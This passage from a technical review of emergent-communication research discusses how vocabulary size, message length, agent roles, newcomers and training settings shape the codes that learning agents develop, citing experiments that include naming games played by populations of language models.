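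Training time is another possible explanation, because agents with fixed roles learn much more slowly. They took about 20 million interactions to reach 95% success, compared with about 500,000 for two-way agents. At that success rate, conventionality was only 16% for fixed roles, against 74% for two-way agents. The extra training therefore didn't produce a shared code, at least with 100 symbols. The test of different vocabulary sizes stopped at two million interactions, when some of the fixed-role populations were still improving, so its exact percentages are less reliable than the trend. The fixed-role population with 100 symbols scored 18% in that test but 13.8% in the main experiment.

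A two-way agent takes turns speaking and listening and uses the same networks for both, so everything it learns from others as a listener changes how it speaks. Toquebiau and colleagues didn't test agents that take turns but keep separate networks, so either feature could explain the result of the comparison.

In populations of 100, success and conventionality were also lower when agents played a batch of 10, 100 or 500 rounds with the same partner before learning from those rounds, and both fell further as the batches grew. Long runs with one partner probably encourage agents to adapt to that partner instead of the group.

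Increasing the group size, however, did little harm. In the two-object scenes, conventionality was 91% with ten agents, 92% with a hundred and 92% with a thousand, after the same number of interactions per agent. Success fell slightly, from 99% to 96%. Kim and Oh found the opposite. The results probably differ because any two of these agents could meet.

### Newcomers

If every conversation already succeeds, it isn't obvious that a shared code is worth having. Its main benefit appears when somebody new arrives.

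Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 100 agents to tell three colours apart, with different imitation weights, until each population succeeded 95% of the time. They then added one new agent, which only listened, and counted the interactions it needed to reach the same success rate. The newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions on average in populations trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 in populations with an imitation weight of 1, which had the most shared codes.

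A newcomer to a population with a shared code has fewer symbols to learn, meets each one more often, and sees it used more consistently. Similar populations of ten agents used about 9 symbols for the colour game when they imitated and about 21 when they didn't. A newcomer hears each symbol less than half as often at 21 symbols than at 9, which fits the difference in learning time.

The experiment varied imitation and kept the vocabulary at 100 symbols, so it gives only indirect evidence about vocabulary size. But for agents with fixed roles, a larger vocabulary lowers conventionality and spreads the speakers' choices over more symbols, and both should slow a newcomer's learning.

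### Two agents who misunderstand each other perfectly

A group can also succeed without agreeing for reasons other than spare symbols. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) studies a game with two states, red and green, and two acts, opening and closing a switch. The sender sees the state but not the act. The receiver sees the symbol but not the state, and chooses the act. Both get the same reward, and neither knows in advance which act suits which state. The agents swap roles, invent symbols when they need them and forget any symbol they haven't used recently. Each agent keeps separate records for sending and receiving.

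In 1,000 runs with two agents, the agents always learned to earn the full reward and used about two symbols. But in about 40% of the runs, the two agents had opposite codes.

Suppose the switch should be open for red and closed for green. With symbols A and B, there are two possible codes. In code 1, A means red and B means green, and in code 2 the meanings are swapped. Ann speaks in code 1 but listens in code 2, and Ben does the opposite. When Ann sees red, she says A and Ben opens the switch. When Ben sees red, he says B and Ann opens it. They never fail, although Ann would close the switch if she heard her own word for red.

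If a third agent, Cleo, talks to both Ann and Ben, she will misread one of them whatever she learns, because Ann says A for red and Ben says A for green. Populations that started with two agents recovered only about 80% of the maximum reward, even after 10,000 more rounds with the newcomer. Agents adapted without trouble in the runs where the original pair had agreed on meanings.

If three agents all talk to each other from the beginning, opposite codes can't last. Ann's listening code has to match the codes that Ben and Cleo speak, so Ben and Cleo must speak alike. Ann and Cleo must also speak alike, because Ben listens to both. All three therefore speak the same code and listen in it. In the simulations, groups of three reached 99% of the maximum reward and used the same meanings in about 98% of rounds. A fourth agent could join without lasting damage.

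The argument holds only if every agent can meet every other. When Kondylidis and colleagues kept Ann and Ben apart, Cleo could again have the opposite code to both of them. The group still earned nearly the full reward, but only about 71% of it after Ann and Ben began to interact. Four agents split into two pairs had the same problem when each agent talked only to the other pair.

This argument also depends on having few symbols. If the three agents had six symbols, each could use two of its own and the listeners could learn all six, as in the fixed-role populations. Forgetting probably prevents this in the simulations, since groups of three used about five symbols early on and about two at the end.

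Private codes with separate symbols only make a newcomer learn more, but codes with opposite meanings make it impossible for the newcomer to succeed with everyone unless some agent changes its code. An agent that uses the same knowledge to speak and listen can't have opposite codes, because Ann, for example, would read A the way she uses it. The shared networks of the two-way agents prevent opposite codes even in a group of two.

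### When a large group needs spare words

Even agents that use one record for both speaking and hearing can settle on a poor code if the vocabulary is small. Lipowska and Lipowski (2018), in *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, simulated 10,000 urn learners who named ten objects with 20, 30, 40, 50 or 70 words. Any two agents could meet. The speaker picked an object and a word for it, the hearer guessed the object, and both reinforced the link between the word and the object if the guess was right.

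With 50 or 70 words, the population soon succeeded almost every time and used nearly one word per object. With 20, 30 or 40 words, success stayed much lower even in long simulations, because some words meant more than one object. This happened even though ten words would have been enough for a perfect code.

The learning rule may explain why the agents needed so many words. In most of these simulations, the probability of choosing a word was proportional to the square of its count instead of the count itself. An agent with three balls for A and one for B picks A nine times in ten, while an ordinary urn learner picks it three times in four. Early chance choices therefore quickly become habits. If ten objects each got a random word, all ten words would be different only 7% of the time with 20 words, but 38% of the time with 50. With a large vocabulary, fewer objects share a word at the start,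 so the agents have fewer clashes to resolve before their habits form. With ordinary urns and 50 words, the population also reached a good code, but took about ten times as long.

Bringing beginners into the group can serve the same purpose as spare words. Lipowska and Lipowski changed the game so that, one time in 10,000, a beginner with no preferences replaced the agent about to speak. With 30 words, this slight turnover raised the success rate considerably and produced a clear word for each object. Beginners learn whatever is most common around them, so they help the group abandon a clashing word that its older members would never give up. Earlier work on pairs of agents found a similar benefit from forgetting.

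### How many names can compete

In the naming game, agents only have to agree on a name for a single object, so their signals don't need to distinguish between meanings. One name is enough, and the group has to discard any others.

*A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes the simplest version. Each agent starts with an empty list of names. A speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer doesn't have the name, it adds it. If the hearer does have it, both agents delete all their other names. So if Ann knows "bip" and "dod", Ben knows "bip" and "kav", and Ann says "bip", both keep only "bip".

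In this version the group sets its own vocabulary. The agents invent about half as many names as there are agents, so a group of 2,000 invents about 1,000, and one survives. Each agent keeps a list of the names it remembers. The peak length of the average list grows with the square root of the population, so it doubles when the group is four times as large. If agents meet only a few fixed neighbours, the lists stay short however large the group is.

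Pickering, Szymanski and Lim (2015), in *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities*, calculated how long agents take to agree on a name when K names compete at the start. Each agent begins with one name, and all the names are equally common. The number of conversations per agent before everyone agrees grows roughly as ln N × ln K, where N is the number of agents. Going from 10 names to 100 therefore only about doubles the time, because ln 100 is twice ln 10.

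Stubborn agents, who always use the same name, can win over the group more easily when there are more names to choose from. With two names, they need to make up about 10% of the group to win over everybody else. With K equally popular names, the number needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/K, down to a small constant, because each rival name has fewer supporters.

### Language models choosing a letter

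In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of the same language model play a naming game. In each round, two random agents each chose a letter from a list, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The order of the list changed every time. Each agent could see its last five rounds, and its prompt didn't mention a larger group.

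Flint Ashery and colleagues tested four models with a pool of ten letters. Groups of each model came to use a single letter, three of the models by the fifteenth population round. They also tried pools of 2, 6 and 26 letters with one of the models, Llama 3, and the groups agreed each time. The researchers describe the effect of pool size on speed as "nuanced, though not dramatic", which is at least compatible with the slow growth that Pickering and colleagues calculated.

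The largest pool didn't test size alone, though. It was the whole alphabet, and individual agents strongly preferred the letter A before they had played, so every group settled on A. With language models, a large pool can make agreement easier than a small one if it adds a name the agents already favor.

The order of the list can have the same effect. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a game with ten names in which five models matched on the first name in the list in all of the first twenty interactions. When each agent saw the names in a different order, those models took 75 to 129 interactions to agree, compared with a median of 2,076 in the classical naming game. Much of the models' speed therefore comes from preferences that copies of the same model already share.

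Groups can also favour a name that no individual favours. Given a choice between Q and M, single Llama 3 agents picked each letter about half the time, but all 40 groups settled on M. The agents mostly repeated a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure, much like the human players in the signalling experiments. After two rounds, however, they treated the letters differently. In the newer Llama 3.1, an agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this add up over many conversations.

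The preference also affects how easily a group can abandon a letter it has agreed on. In games with two letters, the share of stubborn agents needed to overturn the agreed letter ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues didn't repeat this test with larger pools, so the prediction that more names make a stubborn minority stronger remains untested for language models.

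Larger groups make the winning name more predictable. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up by Flint and colleagues, who found that above a certain group size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words.

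## When messages are strings of symbols

Most agents in the population experiments sent one symbol at a time, so a small vocabulary gave them few messages. Agents that send strings of L symbols from a vocabulary of V symbols have V^L possible messages, which can be a large number even when V is small. This is partly why the foraging agents managed with four symbols.

| Symbols V | String length L | Possible messages |
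|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 |
| 2 | 20 | about 1 million |
| 8 | 9 | about 134 million |
| 100 | 20 | 10^40 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10^60 |

Counting the possible strings shows whether the agents have enough messages for every meaning, but not whether they reuse symbols in a structured way. In a structured, or compositional, code, each part of a message has its own meaning, so the messages for "red circle" and "red square" share the part that means red. Agents with such a code can describe combinations they have never seen, which they couldn't do if each object had its own arbitrary string.

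*Compositionality and Capacity in Emergent Languages* (Gupta, Resnick and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a structured code needs slightly longer messages but much less memory than a code that names each object separately. Five shapes in five colours make 25 objects. Giving each object its own string of bits takes 5 bits, because 2^5 = 32, and the agents must remember 25 names. A structured code takes 6 bits, 3 for the shape and 3 for the colour, but the agents only have to remember 10 names, one for each shape and each colour.

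Many researchers have suspected that scarcity leads agents to develop structured messages, since agents that can't name everything separately would have to build messages from reusable parts. But a designer can limit symbols, messages or memory, and the example suggests that a shortage of messages could work against structure.

### Sixty-four symbols, then twelve, then four

The best-known evidence for scarcity comes from *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017). In its game, an answerer sees an object with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles (such as dotted or filled), which makes 64 possible objects. An asker, who can't see the object, has to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, and only the asker is told which two. The agents take turns sending single symbols for two rounds, so the answerer's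 message is a string of two symbols. Both agents learn by REINFORCE.

Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on about 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. Every colour, shape and style in the test was familiar, but the combinations were new.

| Asker's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers round one | Possible answer pairs | Both attributes right, familiar objects | Both right, new objects |
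|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 4,096 | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 144 | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 16 | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer had 4,096 possible pairs of answers for 64 objects. It mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair that identified the whole object. Some objects had several such pairs, and none of the pairs helped with a new object.

In Kottur and colleagues' experiment, the asker used its first symbol to indicate which two attributes it needed, and the answerer used an arbitrary pair of symbols for each of the 16 possible answers. The second symbol in a pair had no meaning without the first. The researchers had expected the agents to give roughly one symbol to each colour, shape and style, for which twelve symbols would have been enough.

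Only the agents in the last row developed a structured code. The asker had one symbol each for colour, shape and style. The answerer's symbol 1 always meant blue in reply to the colour question but could mean something else in reply to the shape question, so four symbols covered twelve meanings.

For these agents, any code that works perfectly for all 64 objects has to be structured. The answerer can't remember the first round, so each answer depends only on the object and the latest question. Two answers make 16 pairs, exactly the number of combinations of two attributes, so they can't also carry information about the third. With three question symbols, each has to be used in two kinds of task. Suppose the asker uses X when it needs colour and shape, and also when it needs colour and style. The first task requires the answer to X to depend only on colour and shape, and the second only on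 colour and style, so it must depend on colour alone. By the same reasoning, the answer to each of the other two question symbols must depend on a single attribute.

This argument holds only if the vocabulary is small, the answerer has no memory and the tasks overlap. An answerer with four symbols and a memory could still use arbitrary pairs. Kottur and colleagues cut the vocabulary from 12 to 4 and removed the memory in the same step, so their results can't separate the effects of the two changes.

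Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, reran the game and varied them separately. They also made the test harder by withholding every object with a certain pair of attributes, such as all green, dotted objects. In the original test, an agent with one word for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled" could combine them to describe a new filled red triangle without a word for red.

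Cogswell and colleagues ran each version 16 times and found large differences between runs, which Kottur and colleagues hadn't reported. The small vocabulary without memory was still clearly the best combination. Removing the memory alone made no difference when the same two agents always played together, and only a small difference in groups. So shrinking the vocabulary probably accounts for more of the original improvement than removing the memory does.

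Regularly replacing agents with beginners also helped. Cogswell and colleagues trained five askers and five answerers together, replacing one of each at regular intervals. This raised success on new combinations in every vocabulary and memory setting, including 64 symbols with memory, and from 13% to 46% in their best configuration. Beginners learn a code with reusable parts faster because they have less to memorise, so such codes are more likely to survive the turnover. A designer can therefore encourage structure without restricting the vocabulary.

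### A million meanings and 24 bits

If arbitrary names use up memory, limiting the size of the agents' networks might produce structure. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, the longer report of the study that contains the shapes-and-colours example. They used six attributes with ten values each, which gives a million meanings. The sender described all six values in a string of bits, and the receiver had to reconstruct them. The vocabulary was always two symbols, but the researchers varied the length of the string from 19 to 25 bits and the size of the networks from about 72,000 to 1.5 million weights, with ten runs for each combination.

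A million meanings need at least 20 bits, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. A code that gives each of the six attributes its own bits needs 24, because ten values take 4 bits. With 20 to 23 bits, the agents can give every meaning its own message but cannot use this fully structured code.

No network succeeded with 19 bits, as expected, and none succeeded with 20. The larger networks began to succeed at around 22 bits, where success was possible only with a code that wasn't fully structured. The smallest networks that could solve the task needed a string long enough for a structured code. At 24 bits, the best runs produced perfectly structured codes across the range of network sizes.

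Resnick and colleagues measured structure with residual entropy. They divide the bits of the message among the attributes in whichever way works best, then calculate how much uncertainty about each attribute remains after reading only its own bits:

residual entropy = average over attributes of H(attribute | its bits) / H(attribute).

A perfectly structured code scores 0 and a code with no such structure scores 1.

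These results support half of the hypothesis, that networks need a minimum size. Below about 366,000 weights, some runs failed even with enough bits. Resnick and colleagues also expected very large networks to memorise arbitrary names, but this rarely happened. In one exception, a run with 971,400 weights and 24 bits got every familiar meaning right and every new combination wrong. Further runs with up to 1.5 million weights showed no upper limit on network size, and neither did a smaller game with 10,000 meanings. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the large number of training examples may have forced the networks to generalise.

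Some later work treats this hypothesis as a result. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) cites the study as showing that too much capacity leads to memorisation, and uses this to argue that its own narrow channel favours structure. The study's experiments support a minimum size for the network and the channel, but they provide almost no evidence that either can be too large.

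In the bit-string game, a fully structured code was impossible with messages shorter than 24 bits. The answerer in the question game also had few messages, but 16 pairs were enough because the asker's question specified which part of the object to describe.

### More symbols or longer strings

Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, tested four combinations of vocabulary size and maximum message length: 3 symbols in strings of up to 3, 5 in strings of up to 5, 100 in strings of up to 20, and 1,000 in strings of up to 20. They ran three games with pictures of coloured shapes and photographs of birds. In each game, a teacher sees pictures marked as targets or distractors and sends a message to help a student sort them. In the reference game, the target is one picture. In the set game, the targets are different pictures that fit a concept, such as "red triangle"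 or "blue or rectangular". The concept game works like the set game, except that the teacher and student see different pictures, so the message has to describe the concept itself.

Training in the concept game was unstable and often failed for shapes with the smallest channel and for birds with the largest. Otherwise, accuracy tended to rise with channel size, both for concepts seen in training and for new ones.

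The two failures probably have different causes. The shape game has 312 concepts, too many for 27 messages to distinguish. The bird game already had 10^40 messages with 100 symbols, more than it could need, so the failure with 1,000 symbols probably happened because the agents had ten times as many symbols to learn. The maximum length stayed at 20 in this comparison, so only vocabulary size changed, while the other steps changed V and L together. Mu and Goodman report no similar failures for birds with the 27-message channel, even though training included 100 species, so a shortage of messages doesn't always stop agents from learning something useful.

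It is unclear whether the larger channels made the codes less structured. Mu and Goodman measured how closely whole messages matched concepts, and the match tended to weaken as the channel grew. But topographic similarity, which is high when similar concepts get similar messages, didn't fall in the same way, and for shapes it rose, which Mu and Goodman find somewhat mysterious. They attribute the weaker match to accidental symbols, because a single wrong symbol makes a message count as completely new. If one symbol in a hundred is accidental, 95% of five-symbol messages are free of accidents, compared with 82% of twenty-symbol messages.

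The choice of game clearly affected how structured the messages were. For shapes, with 14 symbols in strings of up to five, messages matched concepts with a score of 0.04 in the reference game and 0.66 in the concept game, where 1 is a perfect match. In the reference game, the agents were almost always right but used many different messages for the same concept.

Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, studied the effects of vocabulary size and maximum message length separately. Their agents described pictures of hearts that differed in position, and in some versions also in angle and size. The receiver had to find the target among 64 candidates. The smaller channel had 9 symbols, including one that only ended the message, and allowed one symbol per attribute. The larger had 100 symbols and allowed strings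 of up to 20. Increasing the maximum length made the codes more structured and helped the agents with new combinations of attributes, while increasing the vocabulary had the opposite effects.

This agrees with the idea that scarce symbols encourage structure as long as messages aren't scarce. But in *The Grammar of Emergent Languages*, van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues (2020) found that structure also needs enough symbols. Their agents described small pictures of objects that differed in shape, colour, size and position, and the receiver chose among four pictures. Every pair succeeded at least 95% of the time, with vocabularies of 6, 13 or 27 symbols and maximum message lengths of 3, 5 or 10. The table shows how many different messages the agents sent for 40,000 test pictures, averaged over three runs.

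| Maximum length | 6 symbols | 13 symbols | 27 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 167 | 440 | 616 |
| 5 | 922 | 1,767 | 2,020 |
| 10 | 5,029 | 9,216 | 9,985 |

With a vocabulary of 27 symbols and a maximum length of 10, about 200 trillion messages are possible, but the agents used about 10,000. Raising the maximum length from 3 to 10 multiplied the number of messages in use by 16 to 30, whereas raising the vocabulary size from 6 to 27 multiplied it by 2 to 4.

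Van der Wal and colleagues then ran programs that look for a grammar, meaning recurring groups of symbols that combine by rules. Strings of up to five symbols had no interesting structure. Longer strings were more structured than random ones but far less so than even simple human sentences. All nine channels worked equally well for the task, so task success did not indicate how structured the messages were.

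### Building words from meaningless symbols

In human languages, individual symbols don't usually have meanings. The letters c, a and t mean nothing separately, but together they form the meaningful word "cat", which speakers can combine with other words into larger messages. Linguists call these two levels of combination double articulation. Agents with a large vocabulary don't need it, because they can give each colour or shape its own symbol.

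In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (Gilberti, Storks and Dai, 2026), the sender sees one value of each of several attributes, and the receiver has to name them all from a string of 9 symbols. One version of the task has three attributes with 16 values each. Three other versions imitate verbs, with 42 "roots" and a few small attributes that stand for tense and person. The agents have only 8 different symbols, so they must combine symbols to distinguish all the roots or all 16 values of an attribute.

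The agents had about 134 million possible messages for at most 4,096 meanings. But a single symbol cannot distinguish 42 roots, and two symbols give only 64 pairs, so the agents had to spread each root over several symbols. Nearly all runs exceeded 90% accuracy, the threshold Gilberti and colleagues set for success.

They used byte-pair encoding to find out whether groups of symbols had become something like words. This compression method repeatedly joins the most common pair of neighbouring units into a new unit. If A is often followed by D, AD becomes a unit, which may later be joined with F to form ADF. They stopped at 96 units, about twice the number of attribute values.

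They then calculated how closely each unit was tied to a single attribute. Count how often the unit appears in a message, find the attribute that this count says most about, and subtract the information it gives about the next best attribute:

score = average over units of [ I(count; best attribute) − I(count; second-best attribute) ] / H(count).

Gilberti and colleagues divided the score for the multi-symbol units by the score for single symbols. A ratio above 1 indicates that the units have clearer meanings than the symbols inside them. The average ratio ranged from 1.04 to 11.2 across the versions, and they conclude that double articulation emerged.

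The ratio is weak evidence for this. When Gilberti and colleagues gave every meaning a random string, the ratio was 8.3, about the same as for an artificial language in which every value has its own fixed word (7.8). Random strings score well because their single symbols are almost meaningless, so any chance association between a group and an attribute looks large by comparison. The agents' codes weren't random, since similar meanings got somewhat similar strings, but their topographic similarity was mostly low. Only one code for verbs reached the range of the Spanish and Arabic verbs used for comparison.

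Gilberti and colleagues tested whether the agents' codes merge attributes, as Spanish does when the ending "-amos" expresses several grammatical facts at once. They treated two attributes as one and checked whether the code then looked more structured. In the version with 42 roots, two tenses and three persons, tense and person were the pair most likely to merge in six of eight codes. Merging them adds only one word, because separate words for two tenses and three persons make five, and words for every combination make six. Merging root and tense would take 84 words instead of 44. Human languages show the same tendency, and forms like "went", which merge a root with a tense, are rare.

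Gilberti and colleagues also added a simple pronunciation rule, which penalised the sender for putting two even-numbered or two odd-numbered symbols side by side. The rule cuts the number of acceptable messages from 134 million to 524,288, still far more than the agents need. With the rule, messages split into fewer, longer units. In the first verb version, for example, the average fell from 3.3 units per message to 2.3. This looks more like building messages from whole words placed one after another, but the researchers admit that strings alternating between odd and even symbols are easier to compress whatever they mean.

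The rule didn't reliably give similar meanings similar strings. Topographic similarity, which measures this, rose from 0.09 to 0.15 and from 0.09 to 0.24 in two verb versions. It fell from 0.25 to 0.14 in the third, though the spread between runs suggests that drop isn't reliable. It barely changed in the version with 16 values per attribute.

Every run used 8 symbols, so the experiment can't show that a shortage of symbols caused any of these patterns. Comparing these runs with runs that use 50 symbols, enough for every attribute value to have its own, would test that.

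### Structure is optional

Agents can generalise without a structured code. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) found that agents learned to describe new combinations once they had trained on a large enough set of possible inputs, and that how well they did this did not correlate with how structured their codes were. Denamganaï and Walker also found no correlation in their picture game. These results weaken the usual reason for wanting structure, which is that it helps agents generalise. They also make it risky to infer structure from success on new combinations, including in the question game.

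Chaabouni and colleagues did find that new learners picked up more structured codes more easily, even when their networks were designed differently from the original agents'. This fits the question game, where replacing agents helped, and suggests that structure matters more for a population with newcomers than for a fixed pair.

Agents can also fail to generalise because their messages lack structure. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026), agents learned to communicate how many dots a picture contained. Those that used discrete symbols and were trained on the numbers one to five had an arbitrary message for each number. When they saw more than five dots, they sent the message for five. The paper lists vocabulary constraints among the possible remedies but doesn't test them.

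A small vocabulary helped only to a limited extent in these experiments. Removing spare symbols stops the agents from naming everything separately, which helped in the question game and in the picture game with hearts. But it doesn't make them choose a structured code over the many arbitrary ones that remain, and twelve symbols weren't few enough in Kottur and colleagues' game. The clearest success came when the task and the lack of memory ruled out nearly every other code.

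### Ten thousand symbols for a human-like code

Much of this work aims at codes that resemble human language, and a designer with that goal might want far more symbols than any task needs. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) measures resemblance with a test called XferBench. The test trains a small language model on 15 million symbols of text produced by the agents, then briefly on text in a human language, and measures how well the model predicts more of that human text. The first stage should help the model if the agents' code is statistically similar to human language. The final score is the average over ten human languages.

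Boldt and Mortensen had agents play an ordinary referential game and varied the vocabulary size, message length, number of attributes, network size and several other settings at once. A search program used the score from each combination of settings to choose the next combination. The four main searches tried 1,171 combinations, with vocabularies between 10 and 30,000 symbols.

| Best three codes | Vocabulary available | Message length | Attributes (6 values each) |
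|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,721 | 16 | 11 |
| 2 | 12,496 | 22 | 12 |
| 3 | 8,096 | 18 | 13 |

Boldt and Mortensen recommend a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols and messages of 20 symbols, although their best agents used only about 1,000 different symbols. Only one of the eight earlier systems they looked at used more than 70. Their best codes scored higher than all the earlier emergent codes they tested. They also scored higher than Hindi text, but Hindi scored unusually low, probably because of how the test encoded it. The other human languages scored well above the codes.

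Tasks of this kind don't require so many symbols. The best code described objects with 11 attributes. There are about 363 million possible objects, and three symbols from a vocabulary of 9,721 would be enough to give each one its own string. The receiver only had to pick the target from 24 candidates.

A large vocabulary helps for a different reason. Codes with low entropy always scored badly, and the language model seems to learn little from text that is too predictable. The symbols in the human texts typically had an entropy of about 11 bits. Seventy symbols can't exceed 6.1 bits even if the agents use them equally often, while 1,000 symbols can reach about 10. But the codes Boldt and Mortensen found by searching for the highest entropy, though good, were clearly worse than those they found by searching for the best XferBench score.

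Success in the game had a weaker link to resemblance. In 411 runs with randomly chosen settings, the correlation between accuracy and the XferBench score (lower is better) was −0.40, so accuracy accounted for about 16% of the variation in the score. The searches show which combinations of settings worked, but not how much of the improvement came from vocabulary size, because every setting changed at once.

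The best codes also lacked the word frequency pattern of human language, in which a few words are very common and a long tail of others is rare. The agents used their common symbols about equally often and the rest almost never. Boldt and Mortensen expected something like this, because every object in the game was equally likely and the agents had no incentive to make some words rare.

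## Agents that settle how many symbols to use

The best codes in Boldt and Mortensen's search used about a tenth of the available symbols, and the two-way populations that described faces used about 33 symbols whether they had 35 or 500. If agents leave surplus symbols unused, a designer could supply far more than they need and let training determine how many they use. Several research groups have tried this, often with an extra reward or penalty that discourages waste.

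### A reward for reusing symbols

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) placed simulated agents in a flat world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting the blue agent to go to the red landmark, and could send one symbol per time step or stay silent. The agents had no shared sense of direction, so a sender had to describe the landmark because it couldn't give coordinates.

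The agents had 20 symbols, although nine would have been enough for the hardest version of the task, which involved three agents, three actions and three landmarks. But when Mordatch and Abbeel tried a lower limit, training got stuck in codes that merged different concepts. Urn learners had a similar problem when they had exactly as many symbols as states.

Mordatch and Abbeel therefore kept the limit at 20 and rewarded agents for choosing symbols that were already popular. If the agents have sent n symbols so far, and n_k of them were symbol k, then sending k earns

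log [ n_k / (α + n − 1) ],

where α is a constant that allows for new symbols. With α = 1 and 1,000 symbols sent, a symbol used 500 times earns −0.69 and one used 10 times earns −4.61, so an agent with two synonyms gains by dropping the rarer one. On its own, this reward would be highest if everyone always sent the same symbol. Only the task gives the agents a reason to keep several.

The agents used many symbols early in training, then settled on roughly the number each version of the task required. When there was only one landmark or one type of action, they developed no symbol for it. In tests they scored −0.392, compared with −0.920 for agents that couldn't communicate. Mordatch and Abbeel give no figures for agents trained without the reward for reusing symbols, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed.

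### Economy without a reward for it

Agents may use fewer symbols than they could, even if their reward doesn't encourage it. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) gave a sender an 8-bit number and showed the receiver some of the bits. The sender could send one of 1,024 symbols. If the receiver already knew six bits, it needed only the other two, so four symbols were enough, though the sender could have used 256 to identify the whole number.

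In successful runs, the entropy of the messages stayed close to the minimum the task required, and rose as the researchers hid more bits from the receiver. The one exception was the game in which the receiver already knew all eight bits, where the messages carried plenty of information but the receiver ignored them. Results were similar in a second game, where the agents sorted pictures of two handwritten digits into 2 to 100 classes.

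The number of available symbols made little difference when Kharitonov and colleagues tried 256, 1,024 and 4,096 symbols in the number game and 512, 1,024 and 2,048 in the picture game. All of these vocabularies were large enough for the sender to describe everything it needed to.

Agents may settle on simple codes partly because complicated ones are hard to discover. Kharitonov and colleagues conclude that complicated codes are also hard for two agents to keep coordinated, because some senders started training with more entropy than the task needed and their entropy fell towards the minimum. This effect was stronger when the Gumbel-Softmax temperature was low, which makes the blends of symbols sent in training closer to single symbols.

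Sending less information also made agents less prone to memorising wrong labels. When the researchers gave every training picture a random label, agents trained at a temperature of 10 learned about 80% of the wrong labels within 200 passes through the data. Agents trained at a temperature of 1 learned fewer than 20%, because memorising so many arbitrary labels requires sending a lot of information.

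These results describe only the runs that succeeded, about 20% of those trained with REINFORCE in the number game. In their later search over many settings, Boldt and Mortensen found a correlation of 0.57 between success and entropy, but also many codes that didn't fit a strict minimum. Economy therefore seems to be a tendency that training settings can strengthen or weaken.

### Popular symbols become more popular

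*Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2022) tries to predict which settings matter. Its model, FiLex, is an urn model that reinforces every symbol the sender uses, whether or not the message helps. The urn starts with V symbols, each with a weight of 1/V. Each round, it draws β symbols at random in proportion to their weights and adds α/β to a symbol's weight each time that symbol is drawn.

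The total starting weight is 1 regardless of vocabulary size, so a larger vocabulary only splits this weight among more symbols. Suppose the model draws one symbol per round and adds 1 to its weight. After the first round, that symbol has more than half the total weight. After 1,000 rounds, the model has drawn on average about 5 different symbols with 8 available, 7.1 with 64 and 7.4 with 256. The weights stay more even with more draws per round and smaller additions.

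Boldt and Mortensen compared the model with neural networks in four games. In one, every message earned a reward whatever the agents did. In the others, the receiver had to reproduce a number between −1 and 1, recognise one of 32 classes, or steer to a goal. The table shows the correlation, from −1 to 1, between each of four settings and the entropy of the symbols.

| | Vocabulary size | Training time | Learning rate | Temperature |
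|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLex | +0.67 | −0.53 | −0.87 | +0.93 |
| Every message rewarded | +0.12 | −0.81 | −0.74 | +0.58 |
| Reproduce a number | +0.93 | −0.17 | −0.35 | +0.68 |
| Recognise a class | +0.15 | −0.49 | −0.16 | +0.49 |
| Steer to a goal | +0.36 | −0.81 | −0.84 | +0.68 |

With a fifth setting included, the amount of play between updates, the model correctly predicted the direction of all 20 relationships. But five were weaker than 0.2, and Boldt and Mortensen acknowledge that they developed the hypothesis and experiments partly in parallel.

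The effect of vocabulary size, tested from 8 to 256 symbols, depended on the game. It was strongest when the receiver had to reproduce a number, probably because each additional symbol allows a more precise answer. With 32 classes, additional symbols stop being useful after the first 32.

The table also shows that a designer who sets no penalty still influences the effective vocabulary. Raising the learning rate lowered entropy in every game. Longer training also lowered it, although in the number game entropy fell at first and later rose.

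### Choosing the nearest entry in a codebook

The symbols in most of these experiments are one-hot, so each symbol is equally different from every other. Vector quantisation gives each symbol a position instead. It works like this:

1. The sender's network, called the encoder, turns what it sees into a short list of numbers, such as (0.9, 0.2).
2. The sender compares this output with a codebook, a table of K learned entries that are lists of the same length. K is the vocabulary size.
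3. It picks the nearest entry. If the entries include (1, 0) and (0, 1), the distances are about 0.22 and 1.20, so it picks (1, 0).
4. It sends that entry's number in the table, which takes log2 K bits, and the receiver looks up the entry in its own copy.

Picking the nearest entry blocks the error signal, just as picking a symbol does. During training, the method therefore copies the receiver's error signal straight back to the encoder's output. It also moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output and, more weakly, the output towards the entry.

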